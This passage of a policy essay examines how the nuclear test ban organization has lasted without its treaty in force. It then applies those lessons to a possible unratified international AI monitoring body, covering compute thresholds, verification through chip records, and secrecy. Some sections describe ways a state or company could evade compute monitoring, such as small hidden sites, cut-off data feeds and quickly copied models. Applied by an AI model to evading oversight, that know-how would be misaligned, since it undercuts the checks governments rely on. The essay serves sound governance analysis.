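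The first Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress that year for $31 million, the full American assessment, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Funding Included in State FY 2018 Budget Request*. The restriction was still law in June 2026, when Foster (2026), an Illinois congressman, proposed repealing it in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

The second Trump administration has been cooler towards the Treaty and has declared that it will not ask the Senate to approve ratification (Kimball 2025, *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*). DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control who accused China in February 2026, had earlier criticised the Commission in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, written for the Hudson Institute. He complains that an "interim" body has lasted nearly three decades and costs American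 taxpayers $29 million a year, and argues that it has done nothing to slow the growth of Russian, Chinese or North Korean arsenals. He also accuses Floyd of failing to call out Russia and China after promising American officials that he would.

DiNanno's most concrete complaint is about what he calls double billing. The Defense Department pays to run the American stations, and the United States also pays dues that help run everyone else's. He suggests that the United States pay only its proportional share, about 22 percent, of the upkeep of its own stations and that the Commission cover the rest. The complaint has some merit, since the Treaty would let hosts deduct some station costs from their dues. But his proposal goes much further and could turn the United States, the largest contributor, into a recipient.

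Although DiNanno is hostile to the Commission, he does not propose leaving it. He concedes that the network "ostensibly has some value to the US military", and two of his demands, for clear performance goals and for partners who keep their stations running full time, would improve it.

Hoell warned in 2019 that a complete American departure could mean losing the largest contribution and disconnecting 37 certified American facilities from the network. That contribution is roughly $31 million a year at today's budget, and the 37 facilities are about one in eight of those now certified.

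### Replacing a network before it is complete

The money problems have come as the network is wearing out. The Secretariat has extended the life of major equipment and put off replacing it, but the CTBTO says it cannot keep running equipment past its useful life. In 2023 it proposed a two-stage plan, with the first stage covering 2024 and 2025. Last year it gave members options and prices for the next stage. Mayhew and Höfter report that the technical working group is identifying needs as far ahead as 2048.

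The Secretariat already does more work renewing the network than expanding it. In 2025 it certified one new station and revalidated ten, which means it rechecked their certification after a renovation or a change of equipment. The network is ageing before it is finished, most clearly in the systems that sample radioactive gas, which are the instruments most likely to show that an underground explosion was nuclear. Of the 40 planned, 32 are in place and 26 are certified. The Secretariat installed five systems of a new generation in 2025, while some sites still have no system at all.

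Members disagree about how much of the network's upkeep they should pay for. According to Mayhew and Höfter, some argue that the network exists provisionally, for testing and qualification, and that the Commission should not fully maintain it until the Treaty enters into force. Others answer that neglect now will mean much higher costs later, and that the stations already deliver valuable data. The words "as necessary" in the 1996 resolution leave room for spending less, but pumps and detectors wear out at the same rate whatever the Treaty's legal status. Governments that use the data every day also have a weak case for calling the upkeep premature.

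The freeze has made delay more likely. In its May statement, the European Union warned of growing "technical debt", a software term for postponed work that costs more the longer it is put off. Members have found some money elsewhere by giving up their claim to $12.4 million of the Commission's $26.1 million cash surplus from 2022 and 2023. Of the $12.4 million, $9.9 million went to sustaining the network. Such a surplus depends on members paying their dues, so another is unlikely while arrears are heavy.

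On-site inspection is likely to suffer first. Congress will not pay for it, and the European Union, one of its main supporters, said in August 2026 that future work on inspections had to fit a period of "potential savings" and that the monitoring system should keep its priority. This is sensible when money is short, since governments use the sensors today and cannot use the inspectors. But a Commission whose support depends on its present usefulness will tend to neglect the one tool that could settle an accusation like the one against China.

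### Why the Commission has survived

The Commission has lasted thirty years, and no member has left. It still exists in law because the resolution that created it has no end date, but that does not explain why governments keep paying or why states that reject the Treaty keep their stations connected. There are at least five possible reasons, and the record supports some better than others.

The simplest explanation for why states stay in the organization and fund it is that they want the data. If so, states with a strong use for the data should protect the network even when they dislike the Treaty, as the United States has done. Congress exempted the sensors from its funding limit. The CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States* records a pledge of up to $25.5 million to rebuild one underwater-sound station in the French Southern Territories, a few weeks after another American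 pledge worth $8.9 million. The explanation would look much weaker if a major user switched to its own sensors and let its connection to Vienna lapse. It already fits small states badly, since dozens of signatories have stayed without receiving any data. It also can't fully explain why anyone pays. Hoell writes that funding the Commission maintains American access to the data, but Bush administration officials had noticed that access did not depend on payment.

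Membership also requires little change in conduct, because nearly all the members had no plans to test. Most had given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France and China finished their last series of tests in 1996 and then signed, while India and Pakistan stayed out and tested in 1998. This pattern suggests that states joined once they had finished testing, rather than stopping because they had joined. If a member resumed testing but still paid its dues and ran its stations, that would be good evidence against this explanation, because it would show that the Commission had value even for a state that rejected the ban. The United States and Russia came slightly closer to this situation in late 2025, when both talked about nuclear explosions but neither took steps to leave.

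Civil uses may have widened support, as the Secretariat hopes. Besides the tsunami agreements, it offers training, equipment and scientific conferences, which matter more to many governments than distant nuclear tests. Most members had signed before the Commission released any current data for tsunami warnings, so those benefits cannot explain why they joined, though they could be a reason to stay. Payment records would help test this. If states with warning agreements or new data centres pay their dues no more reliably than others, the benefits have done little more than encourage attendance at meetings. Rich governments evidently think the effort worthwhile. The European Union has given more than €36 million in voluntary contributions since 2006, partly for training in developing countries.

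The roughly three billion dollars that the Commission has already spent may also keep members from leaving. Officials dislike abandoning something expensive, and a state that left would give up its share in a system that nobody could rebuild quickly. But past spending may not matter much, since no member left in the late 1990s either, when there was very little to lose, and DiNanno treats the spending as a reason for complaint. The renewal of the network will be a better test, because money already spent gives nobody a reason to buy replacement equipment. If members pay for it, they must expect the network to be useful in future. If they let stations decay while praising the achievement, past spending was probably a large part of why they stayed.

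Finally, the Commission avoids verdicts. It declined to say what caused the tremors of June 2020, and no government has had to choose between remaining a member and accepting a finding that it cheated. This has surely helped to keep Russian and Chinese stations connected, though it may not be essential. In 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted, over Russia's objections, to let its staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, and Russia remained a member. But that organization had a treaty in force, so a state that left would also have been abandoning binding obligations, a protection the Commission lacks. The Commission's caution has also drawn criticism from DiNanno, who complains that it will not name violators.

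Membership demands so little that few governments have a reason to leave, and the data are useful enough to give some of the richest a reason to pay. These two factors explain most of the organization's support, which civil benefits and past spending reinforce. The organization's practice of not accusing states of testing probably matters most in a crisis, when a host country might otherwise stop its stations from sending data.

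### A body that has never had to restrain a major power

A sceptic can accept all of this and conclude that the Commission has survived because it has so little authority. It has never asked the United States, Russia or China to stop doing something they badly wanted to do. Each had stopped its declared tests before the Commission first met. North Korea did want to test, and the network's detection of its first five tests did not prevent a sixth. When Russian stations stopped sending data in 2019, the Secretariat thanked the operators once data began to return. On this view, keeping every member for thirty years is no achievement, because states do not usually leave an organization that asks only for dues, and many did not pay theirs in 2025.

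The sceptic is right about coercion but less convincing about facts. A government considering a secret test has to assume that the network will record any explosion above a few hundred tonnes unless it is muffled, and that every rival will have the recording within hours. The government may decide against testing without anyone outside learning that it had considered it. Neither the Commission's supporters nor the sceptic can show whether this has happened.

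American law also makes the moratorium on testing seem more fragile than its length suggests. The Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes the 1992 statute, which barred American underground tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". Several states have tested since then, beginning with India and Pakistan, so the statute's prohibition no longer applies. A president who wanted to test would still face political opposition and need money from Congress.

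If the United States or Russia conducted a nuclear test, the Commission could meet at short notice, and Mayhew and Höfter expect the Secretariat to supply members with data and analysis quickly. Members could use the meeting to coordinate a response, but any penalty would have to come from governments acting on their own or through the United Nations. The country that tested would be entitled to attend as a member, and the Secretariat would still need its cooperation because dozens of the stations needed to detect a second explosion are in the United States and Russia.

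## Whether an unratified AI monitoring body could keep authority

Researchers and governments have proposed several kinds of international AI monitoring since 2025, but none has the backing of both the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. A treaty creating a monitoring body could therefore end up like the test ban treaty, with many signatures but no legal force. The Commission has worked without a treaty in force for thirty years, but an AI body would find this much harder because it would lack most of what has sustained the Commission.

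### Proposals for monitoring AI

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

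The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to operate in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the draft can exempt smaller groups.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor them. Neither country would have to stop training, but each would get warning of what the other was doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) starts with companies. Each company would log every job its chips run, including the type of work and the chip-hours used, and publish totals. Outsiders could then see how much of each company's compute went into making models more capable.

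Governments have made vaguer proposals. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission suggested that UN members consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passed agreed levels of capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected global governance of AI at the United Nations that month.

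China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to create it (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The organization's stated aims are cooperation and global governance, which need not include inspecting data centres.

The researchers draw mostly on treaties in force. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, consider the international inspectorates for nuclear material and chemical weapons the strongest precedents. Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the chemical weapons treaty. They cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. Baker (2023) includes the 1996 test ban among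 the treaties reviewed in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, a study of the lessons nuclear agreements offer for AI ones.

Daley draws more directly on the test ban's history. An international panel, the Group of Scientific Experts, spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the Treaty's verification system. He takes this as evidence that governments can test monitoring methods together before they agree on a treaty, and warns that AI would require much shorter cycles. He does not discuss the next thirty years, when the Commission ran the network without a treaty in force, though they provide the best case for a provisional AI body.

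### The argument from the Commission's survival

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments have relied on the Commission's measurements for years although the Treaty is not in force.
2. The Commission could earn this trust because rival states can check its signals, membership requires few sacrifices, the data expose few secrets, and nuclear explosions do not change much from one decade to the next.
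3. An AI monitoring body would have the same advantages.
4. An AI monitoring body could therefore keep its authority without ratification.

The conclusion applies only to factual authority, meaning that governments believe a body's reports. The Commission never had the power to make a state obey, so its record cannot show that an AI body would have that power.

The second premise is plausible but hard to prove from one organization. The Commission may have been able to survive with only three of the four advantages, or it may have needed something else, such as its practice of not accusing anyone. An AI body that lacked one advantage might therefore still keep its authority, but if it lacked nearly all of them, the Commission's survival would be little reason for confidence.

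### What outsiders can detect

Seismic waves from an underground explosion reach stations in countries the testing state does not control. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. Outsiders can find a data centre by its size, electricity use and heat, but its operator can use the same chips to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next, and the building will look much the same.

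Outsiders can still estimate a site's computing capacity from evidence such as its power use and records of chip deliveries. This estimate puts an upper limit on what the owner could train there in a given time, but doesn't show what the owner has trained.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. If a treaty had banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a monitor relying on outside estimates might have wrongly accused Anthropic of breaking it.

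Monitors would have to enter the data centre or receive records from its chips to count the operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) acknowledges that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but argues that physical inspections can often replace them. Even a perfect count would not show what a model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear monitoring rests on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance.

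An AI monitoring body that depends on access would also lack the Commission's best protection against an uncooperative host, which is that other types of station can still detect an event. Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data in 2019, but seismic and infrasound stations recorded the explosion at Nyonoksa. If a host disconnected a data centre from the AI monitoring body, the body would have no other instruments to measure what the chips were doing.

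Governments would have other evidence, including chip sales, power use, whistleblowers and intelligence reports, but they would keep much of it secret, so other states would have to trust their claims. The Commission's seismic data are more useful in a dispute because the accuser and the accused receive the same recordings.

### No halt to protect

The major powers had stopped their declared nuclear tests before the Commission first met, so it has monitored a restraint that already existed. The European Leadership Network (2025) credits the Treaty with halting most nuclear tests, though much of the halt may be due to those earlier decisions.

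Companies are still training more capable models, so an AI monitoring body would have no existing pause to protect. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a worldwide slowdown and warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (The Straits Times, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development*, 2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), a real pause would require major companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop together under rules everyone could verify.

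In September the company's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits and cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures. If the companies adopted such limits and kept to them for some years, a monitoring body would have an established practice to protect.

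American companies have so far accepted a milder restraint. Leading developers have made voluntary safety commitments, but these do not stop them from training more capable models.

Outside evaluators could still help an international body get started. Evaluators who already know the companies' systems could later send it agreed measurements, much as national institutes run stations for the Commission. But a company can limit what its evaluators see and publish, and the Chinese government would have little reason to trust their reports unless its own experts could repeat the checks.

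An AI body would share one political advantage with the Commission, because most countries do not build the most capable models and could join without giving anything up. The September statement also asks that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations of AI. A body that provided these could attract members, as the Commission does with training and tsunami data. But it might have more than a hundred members and still know nothing about what American and Chinese companies were training.

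The country in the lead would be the hardest to recruit. Daley expects two rivals to value an exchange of warnings if neither is sure that a lead would last. A leader that expected a permanent advantage would have no reason to share warnings. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The United States may therefore have more reason to stay out. China may also be cautious, because inspectors would learn exactly how much computing capacity it has.

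### Secrets in the chip records

Seismic data can embarrass the country that hosts the station, but they reveal little about how its factories or laboratories work. Records from AI chips would reveal much more. Daley lists what a monitor might learn while checking a single training run, including how quickly a country can bring computing capacity into use, which sites do national security work and how a company organises its most valuable process. Even simple totals, collected over several months, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival might use future AI to infer from stored records.

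A company may want to withhold much of the evidence an outside evaluator relies on. The evaluator METR had extensive access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up AI research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing evidence.

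That was a fairly open arrangement for a private company, and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several organizations. But readers of the METR report have to trust METR because they cannot repeat its analysis, whereas governments do not have to trust the Secretariat in this way because they receive the recordings themselves. An AI body that published only conclusions would need its members' trust from the start, and rival governments would be slow to give it.

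Daley proposes designing systems that separate the fact a monitor needs from all other information. For example, a chip might produce a coded proof that it stayed below a limit without revealing what it computed. The inspected party could also check what the monitor collected and kept. Daley cites work that reduces leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but considers the method unproven against a hostile state.

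Published totals would expose less but would also be less precise. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That could be accurate enough for their purpose, which is to check how a company divides its compute between research and customers, but it would not be enough to find a single hidden run. For a company with computing capacity equal to 500,000 H100s, 6 percent is 30,000 chips. At 40 percent of their rated speed, these could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days.

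### A limit that has to keep moving

The Commission's slowness has done limited damage because the physics of nuclear explosions does not change. A seismometer installed in 1998 can still detect a test today. An AI body would probably start by limiting or monitoring compute, but the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. The table shows this rate applied to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. Its figures are based on a 100-day training run on H100 chips at 40 percent of their rated speed. The power figures are based on 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling.

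| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | H100 chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,700 | 14 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.5 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 0.5 megawatts |

The first site would be a large industrial installation. The last could fit in an ordinary building, and outsiders would be unlikely to find it from its heat or power use. Evidence so far suggests that a state hiding a nuclear test in a cavity can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 70 at most. Improvements in AI training would exceed that factor in less than four years and then continue.

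Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods, and would check on researchers through interviews and whistleblowers. This would slow the change shown in the table, but it would also make the treaty far more intrusive than the test ban, which lets weapons laboratories keep doing research.

Anthropic's figures suggest that governments may already have set some limits too high. The Biden administration's AI order, now revoked, required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, so it would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply on the same page points out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. If only those models have the dangerous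 capabilities, a limit near 10²⁶ might still catch them.

Counting operations has also become harder. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the European Union drafted its AI law, the first stage of training used 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute. Developers now gain much of a model's ability from other methods, such as later rounds of training and data that other models generate. A rule that ignores these methods can miss progress.

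OpenAI's proposal would help with part of this problem. It uses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it would reflect better methods as well as more chips. But Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit based on loss alone would not account for any abilities a model gained in that stage.

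Whatever the measure, someone would need the power to change it quickly. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. The Commission has no comparable power over the Treaty's terms, which states cannot amend before entry into force. If an AI treaty wrote its limit into the text and then failed to enter into force, the provisional body could spend years monitoring against an outdated limit.

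### A data centre stops sending records

Suppose 120 states have signed a treaty banning training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but one required ratification is missing. A provisional body receives signed records from large data centres. One site has 30,000 H100-equivalents, and its owner has declared that it uses them only to serve customers. After 40 days the records begin to look like those of a training run. The site performs about 10²⁴ operations a day, so it has already performed 4 × 10²⁵ and would reach the limit in another 60 days. The secretariat asks for an explanation. The next morning the records stop, and the host government blames a network fault.

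The fault may be real. If 100 monitored sites each delivered 95 percent of their records, about five would send no data on an average day. The timing is suspicious, as it was in Russia in 2019, but it does not prove a violation. Satellites may show that the building is still warm, but it would be warm during either a banned run or an ordinary day of serving customers.

A provisional body with the Commission's powers could contact the operator and tell its members when the records had stopped, but it could not send inspectors. Other governments could threaten to stop selling chips to the host, though some would hesitate over a possible cable fault. The run would be complete on day 100. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so someone could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive. Daley warns that governments get no advance warning if a monitor detects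 a run only after someone has copied the finished model.

If the treaty were in force and had the test ban's inspection procedure, the timetable would be adequate. The host would have 72 hours to explain, the council would vote, and inspectors could arrive with most of the 60 days left. They might still find little, because an operator can erase a disk in minutes, whereas radioactive gas from a nuclear test stays detectable for weeks.

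Two changes would strengthen the provisional body. First, a sealed meter could store records at the site and send the backlog once the connection returned. A complete backlog with valid signatures would clear an honest host. Second, the members could agree in advance that the body would count every hour without records as an hour of training at full capacity. The site's account would then grow by at least 10²⁴ operations a day until the host supplied the missing data. The secretariat could apply this rule without accusing anyone, and a host with an innocent fault would want to fix it quickly.

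Permanent inspectors would make an even bigger difference, because they would still be in the building when the connection failed and could see whether the network was at fault. A host with something to hide would have to expel them, and other governments would find that much harder to excuse than an outage.

### Terms that would help

The drafters of an AI treaty would first have to choose a rule for entry into force. The test ban treaty must be ratified by 44 listed states, which gives each of them a veto. Requiring a set number of ratifications from any states, like the 65 in the chemical weapons treaty, would avoid that, but an AI treaty could then take effect without the United States or China and have very little to monitor.

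Negotiators might instead require ratification by states that host a certain share of the world's AI computing capacity. Such a rule would not name particular states, but it can still give one large state a veto, as happened with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The protocol needed ratifications from industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with about 36 percent, refused to ratify, the protocol could not reach the threshold without Russia, which had 17 percent. It took effect only in 2005, after Russia had ratified.

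It would be safer to include a fallback clause that let the states that had ratified vote to apply the treaty among themselves if it were not in force after, say, three years. The clause should also settle what happens to the monitoring equipment, because the Commission's supporters never solved the problem of its network being jointly owned. A superpower that refused to ratify could still stay out, but it could no longer delay the treaty for everyone else.

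Access to sites from the first day matters more for AI than it did for the test ban, whose stations detect signals from far away. Routine visits would probably work better than inspections that begin with an accusation. The chemical weapons treaty lets any party demand a surprise inspection of another, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that nobody has ever carried one out. The threat may have been enough to deter cheating, or governments may prefer to avoid the confrontation. Either way, a provisional body should not depend on a power that states are reluctant to use.

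Before a crisis occurs, the members should also agree on what the body may publish. The Commission had no mandate to release its radiation readings during the Fukushima accident, and its members settled the question of sharing earthquake data only after a tsunami. An AI body could have standing permission to announce, within a day, that a site had stopped sending records, while keeping the records themselves confidential. It could also adopt METR's practice of disclosing when a host has removed evidence and whether the conclusions depend on that evidence.

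Finally, the body needs money that no government can easily withhold. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the members of the ruling council would fund the body and set its budget by consensus. With only two members at first, either could freeze the budget, and if one stopped paying, the gap could be much larger than the Commission's 16 percent shortfall in 2025.

A levy on AI chips might be more reliable. A 0.1 percent levy on $140 billion of chip sales would raise about as much as the Commission's annual budget. Only a few companies make these chips, so collection would be fairly simple, and the receipts would help the body count the chips. Governments would have to require the levy by law, and the country where the largest chip designers are based could repeal it, though repealing a law takes more effort and attracts more attention than paying a contribution late.

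### The price of stronger terms

Each of these terms gives a major power another reason not to sign. The history of the test ban supports this objection. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They disagreed about other matters too, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required inspection. The United States, Russia and China signed a treaty with weaker terms in 1996, and their stations have supplied useful data since.

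The signs for AI are no better. Neither the United States nor China signed the September statement, even though it called for testing before release and only suggested an international body. Daley adds that better monitoring technology can reduce the chance of a deal, because an instrument that detects more cheating may also reveal more secrets. Opponents of a deal can then demand more proof of compliance, knowing that the other side will refuse the access needed to provide it.

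Major powers sometimes accept strong terms. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the chemical weapons treaty, which allows surprise inspections. But the 1963 talks are a better guide for now, because the three countries gave up chemical weapons when they no longer considered them very useful, while many people in Washington and Beijing see advanced AI as a future source of power.

Weak terms would do more harm to an AI monitoring body than they did to the test ban organization. The provisional Commission had no inspectors, but it could still record seismic waves, so its members received something valuable while they waited. A provisional AI body without access to data centres would have only companies' declarations and outside estimates, and the Anthropic figures show how wrong such estimates can be. It might keep its members for decades because membership would require so little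 of them, but its reports would have little influence in a dispute between the United States and China.

If negotiators cannot get all the stronger terms, they should therefore give up access last. They could drop the ban and begin with warnings, as Daley suggests, or limit the body to a few of the largest sites. Scher and colleagues also recommend transparency and confidence-building before any limits. A first trial might involve one data centre in each country, where technicians from both sides would test what their instruments could detect and what secrets they would expose. In October 2026 American and Chinese officials were discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities, so a visit to a data centre may also be possible.
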